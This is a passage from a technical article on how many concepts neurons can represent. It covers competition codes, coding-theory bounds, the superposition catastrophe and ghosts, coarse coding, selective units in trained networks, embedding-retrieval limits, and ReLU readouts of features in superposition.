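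Fixing the number of winners at k also makes each pattern easier for another unit to detect. Two different sets of k neurons share at most k − 1 neurons, so a unit with weights of +1 from the k neurons in its pattern and a threshold of k − 1/2 responds only to that pattern, without needing negative weights.

### Competition between whole patterns

A network can use all 2^N states if whole patterns compete. One way to do this is with a Hamming network, which adds a second layer with one unit for every pattern. Each unit counts how many of the N neurons match its pattern, and MAXNET then picks the unit with the most matches. If on is +1 and off is −1, the count is N/2 plus half the weighted sum of the activities. In Leung's example, the two stored patterns are 1000 and 0001. The input 1100 matches the first in three neurons and the second in one, so the first wins.

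If the network stores all sixteen patterns of four neurons and receives 1010, the unit for 1010 scores 4. Four units score 3, six score 2, four score 1, and one scores 0. With ε = 1/15, the first step silences the eleven units that score 2 or less. The activity of the four units that scored 3 falls to about 1.07, then 0.71, 0.45, 0.25 and 0.09, and reaches zero at the sixth step. The unit for 1010 can then turn on the neurons in its pattern and turn off the others. If a second concept partly disturbs the activity, the network still settles on a single pattern.

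With 100 neurons, this arrangement would have 2^100 possible outcomes, about 1.3 × 10^30, and would need that many units in the second layer. Competition would correct no errors, because every state would already be the best match for some stored pattern.

Whole groups can also compete without a second layer. In *Learning winner-take-all competition between groups of neurons in lateral inhibitory networks*, Xie, Hahnloser and Seung start with a network in which every neuron inhibits every other. For each group they want to store, they remove the inhibition between its members. Two neurons then inhibit each other only if no group contains both.

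Let α be the strength of each neuron's excitation of itself and β the strength of the inhibition between rivals. If two rivals are both active, any difference in their activity feeds back with strength α + β and decays at rate 1. When α + β exceeds 1, the difference grows until one neuron is silent. Rivals therefore cannot both stay active, although members of the same group can.

This pairwise rule sometimes permits combinations that nobody stored. For example, if the stored groups are neurons 1 and 2, 2 and 3, and 1 and 3, no two of these neurons inhibit each other, so all three can be active at once. In a ring of 15 neurons, Xie and colleagues find no extra combinations when the groups are runs of five neighbours, but five when they are runs of six. Each extra combination consists of three neurons spaced five places apart.

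Pairwise inhibition also cannot reach 2^N. When all neurons receive some input, the patterns that remain are sets of neurons that don't inhibit one another and to which no other neuron can be added without inhibition. John Moon and Leo Moser proved in 1965 that N neurons have at most about 3^(N/3) such sets. A network reaches this limit if its neurons are divided into groups of three and only one neuron in each group stays active. These small local codes combine into a distributed code whose number of patterns grows exponentially with N. For 100 neurons, with one group of four, the number is 4 × 3^32, or about 7.4 × 10^15.

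More varied connection strengths allow other sets of patterns, but not every set. *Encoding binary neural codes in networks of threshold-linear neurons* (Curto, Degeratu and Itskov, 2013) shows that if a network of this type can hold a pattern of several active neurons, it can also hold at least one pair of those neurons alone. If the connections between neurons are symmetric, it can hold every smaller subset of them.

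| Competition | Number of patterns | With 100 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| One winning neuron | N | 100 |
| Ten winning neurons | N choose 10 | 1.7 × 10^13 |
| One winner in each group of three | About 3^(N/3) | 7.4 × 10^15 |
| Half the neurons win | N choose N/2 | 1.0 × 10^29 |
| Whole patterns, one unit for each | 2^N | 1.3 × 10^30 |

The pattern counts in the last two rows differ by a factor of only about thirteen, even though one row requires a single inhibitory unit and the other requires 10^30 units. Competition between whole patterns lets a designer or a learning rule choose patterns that are far apart, which is more useful than the larger number of patterns.

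### How much noise costs

If every state stands for a concept, one wrong neuron changes it into another. To tolerate t wrong neurons, the threshold of a pattern's unit can drop from s − 1/2 to s − t − 1/2, so that the unit fires for every state within distance t of the pattern. Kanerva uses units of this kind, and an exact match is the case t = 0. Any two patterns must differ in at least 2t + 1 neurons, because otherwise some state would be within distance t of both.

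Coding theory, the mathematics of sending messages through noisy channels, gives limits on how many patterns can be this far apart. Let V(r) be the number of states within distance r of a given pattern,

V(r) = 1 + N + (N choose 2) + … + (N choose r).

No two patterns can share a state within distance t of both, and each has V(t) states within that distance, so there can be at most 2^N/V(t) patterns. This limit is called the Hamming bound. To build a code, one can pick any state, cross out every state within distance 2t of it, and repeat with the remaining states until none are left. Each pick removes at most V(2t) states, so this method always finds at least 2^N/V(2t) patterns, a guarantee known as the Gilbert–Varshamov bound.

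Suppose that up to 5 of 100 neurons may be wrong. V(5) is about 7.9 × 10^7 and V(10) is about 1.9 × 10^13, so the largest possible number of patterns satisfies

6.5 × 10^16 ≤ M ≤ 1.6 × 10^22.

Tolerating five errors reduces the number of patterns by a factor of at least 79 million, but the code still has hundreds of trillions of patterns per neuron. If the tolerance stays at 5 per cent as the network grows, the lower bound on the number of patterns grows roughly as 2^(0.53N) and the upper bound as 2^(0.71N). Each additional neuron thus multiplies the guaranteed number by about 1.4, compared with 2 without noise.

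The k-winner codes are poorly protected against errors because two patterns can differ in only two neurons, one winner and one loser that trade places. Erlanson and Abu-Mostafa, in *Analog Neural Networks as Decoders*, increase this minimum distance by placing the neurons in a square grid and making them compete along both rows and columns. If one neuron changes, another in its row and another in its column must change to restore the number of winners, and those two changes require a fourth neuron to change. The minimum distance is therefore 4, which is enough to correct one wrong neuron. A 10-by-10 grid with five winners in every row and column still has about 6.7 × 10^18 patterns.

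These guarantees hold even for the worst choice of wrong neurons. A code can tolerate many more errors when they are random. Meilijson, Ruppin and Sipper, in *Single-iteration Threshold Hamming Networks*, consider 210 neurons, each with a 30 per cent chance of being in the wrong state. The noisy input still matches the correct pattern in about 147 neurons, compared with about 105 for an unrelated random pattern. With 825 unrelated patterns in the memory, the best threshold is 135 matches. The correct unit falls below this threshold in about 3 per cent of trials, and some wrong unit reaches it in about 2 per cent.

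Meilijson and colleagues' network thus works without competition and avoids the roughly M² inhibitory connections between the M pattern units, but it needs slightly more neurons for the same error rate. *On the Computational Power of Winner-Take-All* shows that competition can also replace thresholds, since circuits whose only inhibition is winner-take-all can compute as much as layered networks of threshold units.

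At 30 per cent noise, the number of patterns that a network can reliably tell apart grows at best as about 2^(0.119N). For 210 neurons, this formula gives about 30 million patterns, far more than the network could tell apart with an error rate of 5 per cent. The number does grow exponentially, but the formula is a limit for large N, and small networks fall well short of it.

Marzi, Hespanha and Madhow (2018), in *On the information in spike timing*, give a short argument for why noise does not destroy the exponential growth. They simulate a network that turns the timing of input spikes into patterns of spike counts, and find that the squared distance between two patterns grows in proportion to N. For ordinary kinds of noise, the chance of confusing two patterns falls exponentially with that squared distance, say as e^(−cN). If there are 2^(rN) patterns, the chance of any confusion is at most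 about

2^(rN) · e^(−cN),

which approaches zero as N grows, provided that r·ln 2 is less than c. Adding neurons therefore makes the code more reliable even while the number of patterns grows exponentially, as long as it doesn't grow too fast.

Spreading all the patterns far apart reduces their number and also prevents the code from using overlap to show which concepts are alike. *Combinatorial neural codes from a mathematical coding theory perspective* (Curto, Itskov and colleagues, 2012) compares random codes with codes in which each neuron responds to a region of some space, such as a range of angles or part of a room. The random codes correct errors much better at the same size and sparseness. But in the region-based codes, nearby stimuli have similar patterns, so a mistake usually leads to a nearby stimulus, and the random codes lose most of their advantage once small mistakes are acceptable.

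### Any number of concepts on two neurons

The limit of 2^N applies to on/off neurons. If activities can be any real numbers, two neurons are enough for any number of concepts, as long as only one concept has to win. Place M concepts at equal spacings around a circle of radius 1, so that concept j has the pattern

pj = (cos(2πj/M), sin(2πj/M)).

Each concept's score is a weighted sum of the neurons' activities, with the concept's own unit-length pattern as the weights. When one concept is present at strength 1, its score is 1. Any other concept's score is the cosine of the angle between the two patterns, which is always less than 1. The correct concept therefore has the highest score for any number of concepts M.

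Exact linear readouts would have to give 0 for every absent concept, and these scores do nothing of the kind. With 1,000 concepts, the two nearest neighbours score cos(0.36°), or about 0.99998. The winner leads by

1 − cos(2π/1000) ≈ 0.00002.

For large M the lead is about 2π²/M², so ten times as many concepts leave a hundredth of the lead.

Such a small lead requires extremely accurate scoring. If the weights for a neighbouring concept are all 0.002 per cent too large, that neighbour scores slightly more than 1 and wins. Noise in the two neurons does less harm because it shifts neighbouring scores by nearly the same amount, but moving the activity 0.0032 along the circle is still enough to change the winner.

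When MAXNET applies lateral inhibition to the thousand scores, with negative ones set to zero and ε = 1/999, each step increases the leader's advantage by only 0.1 per cent. It takes about 1,500 steps to eliminate the two neighbours, and by then the winner's activity has fallen to about 0.0001. In the networks of Xie and colleagues, which receive constant input, the strongest candidate need not win. When single neurons compete, any neuron whose input exceeds (1 − α)/β times the largest can win if it starts with enough of an advantage. With α = 0.4 and β = 1, the values in their ring simulations, 295 of the 1,000 concepts on the circle meet this condition.

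On/off neurons need much less precision to tell patterns apart. If we write the states of 100 neurons as lists of +1 and −1 and scale each list to length 1, the closest other patterns to any given pattern differ from it in one neuron and score 0.98. The matching pattern scores 1, so it leads by 0.02. This is a thousand times the lead on the circle, even though there are about 10^30 patterns instead of 1,000.

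If the required lead is fixed, the number of neurons again limits the number of patterns. A lead of at least 1/2 requires patterns at least 60 degrees apart, which allows at most 6 patterns with two neurons, 12 with three, and 196,560 with 24. Higher precision can compensate for having few neurons when a single concept has to win, but it does not prevent errors when patterns are added. On the circle of 1,000, adding equal amounts of two concepts 36 degrees apart produces activity exactly halfway between them, so a third concept, 18 degrees from each, wins.

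## How many concepts can be active at once

N on/off neurons can represent at most N concepts if any combination of concepts can occur, and at most 2^N if only one concept is present at a time. Most real cases fall in between. A visual scene contains several of the objects a viewer could recognise, but never all of them, and a sentence uses only a few of the words its reader knows. In these cases, the number of concepts a code can represent depends on k, the largest number that can be active together.

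### The counting bound

Every set of active concepts needs a state of its own. The number of sets with at most k members is

1 + M + (M choose 2) + … + (M choose k),

and this cannot exceed 2^N. The last term is at least (M/k)^k, so

k·log2(M/k) ≤ N, or equivalently M ≤ k·2^(N/k).

This rule overestimates the exact limit by a factor of at most about 2.7. For 100 neurons, the exact limits are:

| Most concepts active at once (k) | Largest number of concepts (M) |
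|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 × 10^30 |
| 2 | 1.6 × 10^15 |
| 3 | 2.0 × 10^10 |
| 5 | 2.7 million |
| 10 | About 4,600 |
| 20 | 274 |
| 50 | 101 |
| No limit | 100 |

Allowing a second active concept cuts the limit to roughly its square root. At k = 20 there are fewer than three concepts per neuron, and a code that allows up to 50 active concepts has room for only one more than a code with no limit at all. (Exactly half of the subsets of 101 concepts have 50 members or fewer, which makes 2^100 sets.)

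For a fixed number k of active concepts, the number of neurons needed grows only with the logarithm of M, the total number of concepts. A code that can represent any ten of a million concepts at once needs at least 178 neurons, and one that can represent any ten of a billion needs at least 278.

A code can reach the exact limit by listing all the permitted sets of concepts and using each set's position in the list, written in binary, as its pattern. But the individual concepts then have no patterns of their own, so adding one concept to a set can change every neuron, and with 100 neurons the decoder needs a list of about 10^30 entries. Practical codes give each concept a pattern and combine the patterns of the active concepts, which reduces capacity. Networks that add random patterns can carry about half a bit per neuron, according to *Theory of the superposition principle for randomized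 connectionist representations in neural networks* (2017), while the counting bound allows one bit per on/off neuron. At half a bit per neuron, the limit for ten active concepts on 100 neurons would be about 150 instead of 4,600.

### The superposition catastrophe

The simplest way to combine on/off patterns is to turn on every neuron that is on in any of them, an operation called OR. Combining 0011 and 0101 gives 0111, which may be the pattern of a third concept. Thirteen pairs of four-neuron patterns produce 0111, so no decoder can tell which pair was present. Frank Rosenblatt described this problem in the early 1960s. It is called the "superposition catastrophe", a term for which Christoph von der Malsburg's 1986 work is usually cited. *Selectivity in Neural Networks* (Martin, 2021) recounts Rosenblatt's example of a network with one neuron each for "triangle", "square", "upper" and "lower".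 A triangle above a square turns on all four neurons, and so does a square above a triangle.

Adding the patterns preserves more information than combining them with OR, because a neuron that two concepts share becomes twice as active. But different pairs of concepts can still produce the same sum. For example, 0011 and 0101 add up to 0112, and so do 0001 and 0111.

When the concepts 0011 and 0101 are active together, their combined pattern is 0111, and the kind of error depends on how downstream units detect a concept. Units that require an exact match detect only the concept 0111, which is absent. A more tolerant unit fires whenever all the neurons in its concept's pattern are on, regardless of the other neurons. Such units detect every concept that is present, but 0111 also activates the units for the absent concepts 0001, 0010, 0100, 0110 and 0111. If every concept's pattern has exactly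 two active neurons, the only false alarm is 0110.

### Ghosts

In *Scaling Properties of Coarse-Coded Symbol Memories* (1987), Rosenfeld and Touretzky analysed memories that tolerate some false alarms, which they called ghosts. Storing a symbol turns on all the neurons in its pattern, and a symbol counts as present if all of them are on. As more symbols are stored, their patterns eventually turn on all the neurons of a symbol that was never stored. Inspecting the memory generally cannot reveal which symbols are ghosts, because a ghost looks the same as a stored symbol.

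The chance of a ghost is easiest to calculate if each neuron joins each concept's pattern independently with probability s. After k concepts have turned on their neurons, any given neuron is still off with probability (1 − s)^k. A neuron rules out an absent concept if it belongs to that concept's pattern and is off, which happens with probability s(1 − s)^k. The absent concept becomes a ghost only if none of the N neurons rules it out. With M concepts, the chance of at least one ghost is therefore about

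M·[1 − s(1 − s)^k]^N.

The best choice of s is 1/(k + 1), so patterns should become sparser as more concepts are active at once. For large k, the number of neurons must grow roughly as 2.7k·ln(M/p), where p is the acceptable chance of a ghost.

Random patterns work better if they all have the same number of neurons, because a pattern that happens to be small easily becomes a ghost. For equal-sized patterns and a 1 per cent chance of a ghost, Rosenfeld and Touretzky fitted the formula

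M ≈ 0.0086·e^(0.468N/k).

With 100 neurons, this gives about 100 million concepts for k = 2, 50,000 for k = 3, 1,000 for k = 4 and 100 for k = 5. A local code also represents 100 concepts, and any combination of them can be active without producing ghosts, so shared random patterns are worthwhile here only if fewer than five concepts are active at once.

The two researchers also tested their theory on an existing program by Touretzky and Hinton, which applied if-then rules to a working memory of 2,000 neurons. The memory could hold 15,625 symbols (every triple of letters from a 25-letter alphabet), each with a pattern of about 28 neurons. It stored 48 symbols before the chance of a ghost reached 1 per cent, close to the 51 predicted by the formula for independent membership. According to the counting bound, 466 neurons have enough states to represent any 48 of the 15,625 symbols. Combining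 patterns with OR is convenient, but the memory used about four times that many neurons.

### Codes without ghosts

Ghosts cannot occur if the patterns are chosen so that no k of them together cover all the neurons of another. William Kautz and Richard Singleton studied codes with this property in 1964 and called them superimposed codes. One way to guarantee the property, which Rosenfeld and Touretzky also use, is to give every pattern L neurons and let any two patterns share at most (L − 1)/k of them. Any k patterns then cover at most L − 1 neurons of another pattern, so at least one of its neurons stays off.

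Algebra supplies such patterns. Arrange 25 neurons in five columns of five, numbering both columns and rows from 0 to 4. Give each concept three numbers a, b and c, also from 0 to 4, and in column x turn on the neuron in row

a + bx + cx²,

keeping only the remainder after division by 5. There are 125 concepts, and each has one active neuron per column. Two different quadratics agree in at most two columns, even in this remainder arithmetic, so two active concepts can cover at most four of a third concept's five neurons. Any two of the 125 concepts can therefore be active without a ghost. The counting bound for 25 neurons and k = 2 is about 8,200 concepts, so the guarantee is expensive even in this small case.

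A fixed number of neurons can represent fewer concepts as k, the number that can be active at once, grows. With 121 neurons in an 11-by-11 grid, using quadratic curves as the patterns gives 1,331 concepts, of which up to five can be active at once. To allow ten, the patterns have to be straight lines, any two of which share at most one neuron. There are 121 of these lines, so the code represents no more concepts than it has neurons.

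The number of neurons in the best superimposed codes grows almost as k²·log M. Random codes need at most a constant multiple of k²·log M neurons, and Arkadii D'yachkov and Vyacheslav Rykov proved in 1982 that no code can reduce this by more than a factor of about log k. The k² follows from a rough calculation. Two random patterns of L neurons share about L²/N neurons on average. To keep this overlap below L/k, each pattern can use at most about N/k neurons, and two patterns can share at most about N/k². The number of patterns can grow exponentially with this permitted overlap, so log M is limited to about N/k², apart from the log k factor.

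A superimposed code needs a number of neurons proportional to k², because it has to work for every set of k active concepts, even the k that overlap most with some other concept. Random patterns need a number proportional only to k if they can occasionally produce ghosts (inactive concepts that appear active), because they only have to work for most sets. A brain or a trained network can probably tolerate a few errors on unusual combinations, so the weaker requirement is more relevant to them.

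### Coarse coding

The patterns so far have been arbitrary, but in coarse coding they overlap because the things they represent are close together in some space. The standard analysis comes from the 1986 chapter by Hinton and colleagues. Suppose neurons must represent the position of a dot on a surface, and each neuron is on when the dot falls within its circular zone. If the zones are small and do not overlap, this is a local code, and 1,000 neurons divide a square into about 32 by 32 cells. Larger, overlapping zones give a more precise position.

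Hinton and colleagues measure accuracy by counting how many times the pattern changes as the dot moves along a straight line. The pattern changes whenever the dot enters or leaves a zone. The line passes through every zone whose centre lies within one radius of it, so larger zones mean more changes. If 1,000 zones of radius 0.1 lie at random in a square with sides of length 1, a line across the square passes through about 200 of them and crosses about 400 boundaries. Doubling the radius raises the number of crossings to about 800.

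In a space of d dimensions, the centres that lie close enough to the line fill a cylinder whose cross-section grows as r^(d−1), where r is the radius. The accuracy is therefore proportional to

N·r^(d−1).

The accuracy of a local code is proportional only to the d-th root of N, where d is the number of dimensions being represented. In a distributed code, widening the zone each neuron responds to does not improve accuracy in one dimension, but in six dimensions, doubling the zones' radius makes the code 32 times as accurate. Hinton and colleagues give the example of an edge segment in three-dimensional space, which takes six numbers to describe.

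Hinton's *Lecture on Distributed Representations and Coarse Coding* gives a tidier version, which uses three overlapping grids of large cells to pick out small ones. To distinguish 900 small cells, a local code needs 900 neurons. A grid of cells three times as wide needs only 100, so three such grids, each shifted by one small cell, need 300. Each position turns on one neuron in each grid, and the three active large cells overlap in only one small cell.

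Coarse coding uses neurons more efficiently than local coding because each neuron is active more often. In a local code with 1,000 neurons, each neuron is on for one position in a thousand and carries about 0.01 bits. In a coarse code, a neuron with a zone of radius 0.1 is on for about 3 per cent of positions and carries about 0.2 bits.

The advantage disappears when many items are present. With 22 dots scattered at random over the square, about half of the neurons with zones of radius 0.1 are on. With 100 dots, 96 per cent are on, and the pattern carries almost no information about where the dots are. Each neuron is on whether its zone contains one dot or several, so moving a dot may not change the pattern. Neurons that count the dots in their zones can handle a few close neighbours, but not many. As a rule of thumb, Hinton and colleagues suggest making the zones about as wide as the gaps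 between items that are present together. Coarse coding thus trades resolution, the ability to separate items that are close together, for high accuracy on an isolated item.

Because nearby positions activate many of the same neurons, they also tend to have similar effects on the rest of the network. This is useful if neighbouring positions call for similar responses, as they usually do in spatial tasks, but it makes very different responses to neighbouring positions hard to learn.

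### Binding, separate modules and taking turns

Representing a dot's position takes fewer neurons if one group represents its horizontal coordinate and another its vertical coordinate. Ten neurons in each group can distinguish 100 positions. But two dots that differ in both coordinates turn on two neurons in each group, and the same four neurons are active whether the dots are at (x1, y1) and (x2, y2) or at (x1, y2) and (x2, y1). This is the same binding problem as with the coloured shapes. The number of possible arrangements grows quickly with the number of dots, reaching 120 for five dots that share no coordinates.

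One remedy is to use neurons that respond to combinations of coordinates. The local code does this with one neuron for each of the 100 positions, and coarse coding does it with fewer neurons as long as the dots are far apart. In vision, surfaces are mostly opaque, so, as Hinton points out, there is usually only one visible thing at each location. Separate maps of colour and shape can therefore be matched by position.

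Another remedy is to use separate modules. To represent the fact that chimpanzees like onions, a network can put the pattern for chimpanzees in a module for who does the liking and the pattern for onions in a module for what is liked. Each module holds one pattern at a time, so its patterns can overlap to any degree without mixing.

Modules also use neurons efficiently. If N neurons form k modules of N/k neurons, each module has 2^(N/k) states. One state has to mean that the module is empty, and the rest can represent concepts. With 100 neurons and ten modules, this gives 1,023 concepts, compared with the counting bound of about 4,600. The difference arises mainly because the modules also encode which concept is in which position, which the counting bound does not include.

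The number of neurons needed for any ten of a million concepts shows how much the methods differ:

| Method | Neurons |
|---|---|
| Counting bound | 178 |
| Ten modules | 200 |
| Random patterns of equal size combined with OR, 1 per cent chance of a ghost | About 400 |
| Superimposed code built from cubic polynomials | 1,147 |
| Local code | 1,000,000 |

The drawback of modules is that a concept no longer has a single pattern. A unit that has to detect chimpanzees wherever they appear needs access to all ten modules, and whatever the network learns about chimpanzees in one module has to transfer to the others. Hinton and colleagues propose an extra group of neurons that represents a concept independently of its role and exchanges information with one role module at a time.

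A network can avoid the need for copies by representing one concept after another. Each concept can then use all N neurons and all 2^N states, but k concepts take k steps, and something has to store the earlier ones. Hinton and colleagues apply this idea to whole structures, such as propositions, and suggest that it may explain why people can process only a few structures of the same kind at once. In a lecture, Hinton says that a similar idea might, or might not, explain "the serial nature of consciousness." Theories of neural synchrony describe a faster alternation, in which the neurons for one object fire together in one phase of a rhythm and the neurons for another object fire in a different phase.

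### Do networks learn selective units to avoid the catastrophe?

A local code avoids the superposition catastrophe by giving every concept its own neuron. In 2014, Bowers, Vankov and colleagues argued in *Neural networks learn highly selective representations* that this may be why some neurons in the cortex respond so selectively. Short-term memory has to keep several things active at once, and they expected a network given the same task to develop selective units for the same reason.

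Their recurrent network had 200 hidden units between its input and output. It read a list of one, three, five or seven three-letter words, one word at a time, and then had to turn on the output units for all of them at once, regardless of their order. The vocabulary contained either 30 or 300 words. The researchers looked for units that were local for a word or a letter, using the same 0.5 selectivity threshold as Vankov and Bowers's later work.

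With a vocabulary of 30 words, the network learned every list length perfectly. The number of local units rose with list length and with the overlap between the words' input patterns. In the hardest condition, lists of seven words with overlapping input patterns, an average of 21 of the 30 words had a local unit. With 300 words, there were more words than hidden units, and no unit was local for a word. Units for single letters appeared instead. Networks that learned single words had no letter units, while those that learned lists of three had an average of 6 and those that learned lists of five or seven had an average of 28.

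These results fit the hypothesis, but letter units cannot have solved the problem alone. Five words with no letters in common turn on 15 letter units, and about 40 of the 300 words are consistent with those units. The networks still recalled 80 per cent of five-word lists correctly, so other units must have carried information about which letters belonged together. The networks also had enough states, since the counting bound shows that 46 on/off neurons can represent any seven of 300 words. If the networks needed selective units, the reason was how they learned and read out their patterns. At seven words, where the pressure to avoid the catastrophe was greatest, they recalled only about 20 per cent of lists correctly.

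Martin could not replicate the result. He trained 40 networks of the same size on the same task, using the most heavily overlapping input patterns. They recalled every list from the small vocabulary and 29 per cent of seven-word lists from the large one, slightly better than the original networks, but no unit reached the 0.5 selectivity threshold. The highest selectivity was 0.26 for a word and 0.17 for a letter. Longer lists did not produce more selective units, even by a looser standard.

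The difference may come from the training procedure. The original networks started with unusually large random weights, and Martin found that such networks contain more selective units before training. List length had a stronger effect when he used large starting weights, but he could not copy the original settings exactly because networks with those settings failed to learn in his software. He also points out that the original analysis measured responses only to single words. In his networks, about two thirds of the units that were selective for something at the first position in a list were not selective for the same thing throughout the list.

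A follow-up by the original team, *Why do some neurons in cortex respond to information* (Bowers, Vankov and colleagues, 2015), also weakens the claim that selective units are necessary. The team trained networks to recall words in order. Networks with a vocabulary of 30 words could recall lists of familiar words but failed on new words, while networks with 300 words could do both. Only the 300-word networks developed local units, this time for letters. The team concludes that local codes help a network generalise while it holds several items. But the 30-word networks held several familiar words without local units, so avoiding the catastrophe cannot have required them.

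In *Standard feedforward neural nets cannot support cognitive superposition*, Vanegdom, Nikolaev and Garagnani set a harder test by defining superposition as the ability to hold in mind several representations that were learned separately. The networks of Bowers and Martin were trained on lists throughout, so their patterns could adapt to being combined. People can think of an apple and a car together without such practice, but neither set of simulations tests whether a network could do the same.

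### Letting any k concepts win

Competition can select several concepts instead of one. Suppose each concept's score is a weighted sum of the activities of N neurons, and the k highest scores win. If activities can take any real value, 2k neurons are enough to let any set of k concepts win, however many concepts there are. The circle of concepts on two neurons is the case k = 1.

For k = 2, number the concepts t = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and give concept t the weights (t, t², t³, t⁴). To select concepts 2 and 5, start with the polynomial

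−(t − 2)²(t − 5)² = −t⁴ + 14t³ − 69t² + 140t − 100.

The polynomial −(x − 2)²(x − 5)² equals zero at 2 and 5 and is negative everywhere else. Setting the four activities to its coefficients on x through x⁴, which are 140, −69, 14 and −1, therefore gives concepts 2 and 5 a score of 100 and every other concept a lower score. Concepts 3 and 4 score 96, and concepts 1 and 6 score 84. The same method can select any other pair. Each additional concept in the set requires another squared factor, and therefore two more neurons.

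These lists of weights are the corners of a cyclic polytope, a many-dimensional solid. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) uses the fact that every set of up to N/2 of its corners forms a face, so some direction picks out exactly those corners. If the threshold must be zero instead of varying from set to set, one more dimension is needed. Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026), in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, cite proofs that 2k + 1 dimensions are always enough and that no smaller number works for every set once M is at least 3k + 1.

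The output units in the 2014 simulation also computed weighted sums of the hidden activities. In principle, 15 hidden units would be enough to let any seven words have the highest outputs, and the network had 200. It therefore did not need selective units, either to satisfy this geometric constraint or to have enough distinct patterns for the word combinations.

This construction chooses the activity separately for each set, and the activity for two concepts is not the sum of the activities for each one. It also needs extreme precision. For pairs from 1,000 concepts in five dimensions, Bangachev and colleagues guarantee a margin of only about 4 × 10^−14, when all the lists of weights and activities have length 1. (The margin is half the gap between the lowest winning score and the highest losing score.)

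Requiring a reasonable margin brings back the counting bound in a new form. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, show that activity patterns that select different sets with margin γ must lie at least 2γ apart. Only a limited number of such patterns fit into N dimensions, so

(M choose k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^N.

A graded neuron in effect has 1 + 1/γ states, where γ is the margin, while an on/off neuron has 2. With a margin of 0.1, each graded neuron has 11 states, and selecting any ten of a million concepts takes at least 52 of them.

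This is only a lower limit, and some margins are impossible with any number of neurons. Bangachev and colleagues prove that when M is much larger than k, the best possible margin is about 1/(2√k), and that a margin of this order requires a number of dimensions proportional to k·log(M/k). A margin of 0.1 is therefore impossible once k exceeds about 25. Weller and colleagues list a minimum of 425 dimensions for selecting any 100 of a million documents with that margin, but no number of dimensions would be enough.

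### The limits of embedding-based retrieval

Weller and colleagues studied search engines that use embedding-based retrieval. A model turns each document and query into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and returns the documents with the highest weighted sums. The documents correspond to concepts, and the query corresponds to the activity pattern.

To find out how many documents a given number of dimensions can handle, they left language out and adjusted the embeddings directly. The goal was for every pair of documents to be the top two for some query. They increased the number of documents until the optimisation failed, repeated this for a range of small dimensions, and fitted a cubic curve to the results. Extending the curve to the sizes of real embeddings gave these limits for k = 2:

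| Dimensions | Documents |
|---|---|
| 512 | 500,000 |
| 768 | 1.7 million |
| 1,024 | 4 million |
| 3,072 | 107 million |
| 4,096 | 250 million |

These limits depend heavily on the training method. Weller and colleagues present them as a best case, since a real model also has to work from the text. Their experiments used a loss function called InfoNCE, which compares the relevant documents for a query with all the others at once, and 100 documents needed more than 18 dimensions, although five are enough in principle. Bangachev and colleagues repeated the experiment with a sigmoid loss, which judges each query-document pair separately, and succeeded with far fewer dimensions. The table is therefore better read as a long extrapolation from one optimisation method than as a limit on embeddings.

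Weller and colleagues also tested real models on a dataset called LIMIT. Each of its 50,000 documents lists things that a person likes, and each of its 1,000 queries asks who likes a particular thing. Each query has two correct documents, drawn from the same set of 46, and the queries cover nearly all the possible pairs in that set. Leading embedding models struggled to put even 20 per cent of the correct documents among their top 100, although the task looks easy. With only those 46 documents to search, the best model still put fewer than 60 per cent of the correct ones in its top two. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model that read all 46 documents together with the queries, answered every query correctly.

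A shortage of dimensions cannot explain these failures. The researchers used optimisation to fit all pairs of the 46 documents into 12 dimensions, while the models they tested had between 1,024 and 4,096. *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (2026) reports that two later studies also found that geometry was not the main difficulty in LIMIT and attributed the failures to general problems with learning and the large number of irrelevant documents.

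The number of dimensions can become an obstacle when a query has very many correct documents. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (2026) constructs a retrieval task in which the number of dimensions needed grows exponentially with the size of the task if each document has a single embedding. Since 2k + 1 dimensions are always enough for queries with at most k correct documents, this can happen only if the number of correct documents per query also grows exponentially.

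## Storing more features than neurons when few are active

Exact linear readouts can recover at most N features, but a network that adds together the patterns of its active features can represent more if few are active at once and small errors are allowed. The patterns can overlap if each readout may respond slightly to other features. Capacity then depends on how much this interference builds up when several features are active together.

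### Two features on one neuron

In the example from Shi and colleagues of two on/off features that share one neuron, the neuron's activity is

h = f1 − f2.

Each feature is on with probability p, independently of the other. A rectified linear unit (ReLU), a standard component of artificial networks, outputs its input if the input is positive and 0 otherwise. One ReLU applied to h estimates f1, and another applied to −h estimates f2. When the features are rare, the best linear estimates of f1 and f2 are close to h/2 and −h/2.

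| Active features | h | ReLU estimates of f1 and f2 | Linear estimates of f1 and f2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| First | 1 | 1 and 0 | 1/2 and −1/2 |
| Second | −1 | 0 and 1 | −1/2 and 1/2 |
| Both | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

The ReLU estimates are wrong only when both features are on. The two changes then cancel, and the neuron has the same activity as when both are off, so no decoder could do better. This happens with probability p². R-squared, the share of a feature's variance that an estimate accounts for, is 1 minus the average squared error divided by the variance. The variance of an on/off feature is p(1 − p), so

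R² = 1 − p²/(p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p).

R² is about 0.89 when each feature is active 10% of the time and 0.99 when each is active 1% of the time, and it approaches 1 as features become rarer.

When only one feature is on, which happens about 2p of the time, the linear estimates of both features are off by 1/2. Their average squared error is therefore about 2p × 1/4 = p/2, half the variance. Making the features rarer reduces the error and the variance by the same factor, so R² stays at 1/2. The ReLU does better because its error falls in proportion to p² instead of p.

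Sharing the neuron is worthwhile only if the features are rare enough. The alternative is to give the neuron to one feature and guess the other. Shi and colleagues compare sharing with always guessing that the second feature is off, and find that sharing has the smaller total error when p is below 1/2. Guessing the average value p is slightly better than guessing off, so sharing then has the smaller error only when p is below 1/3.

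The same method works for the three colours on two neurons when only one colour is present. Each colour's readout uses that colour's pattern as weights and then applies a ReLU. This recovers the colour's strength exactly, because the weighted sums for the other two colours are negative and the ReLU sets them to zero. Two colours together cause errors. Red at strength 1 with green at 0.4 gives weighted sums of 0.8 for red, −0.1 for green and −0.7 for blue, so the ReLU readouts underestimate red and miss green. Both strengths can still be recovered from the two neurons' activity. Subtracting the smallest sum from all three and multiplying by 2/3 gives 1, 0.4 and 0, and this works whenever at least one colour is absent. The number of features a code can hold therefore depends on the decoder as well as the patterns.

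### Nearly orthogonal directions

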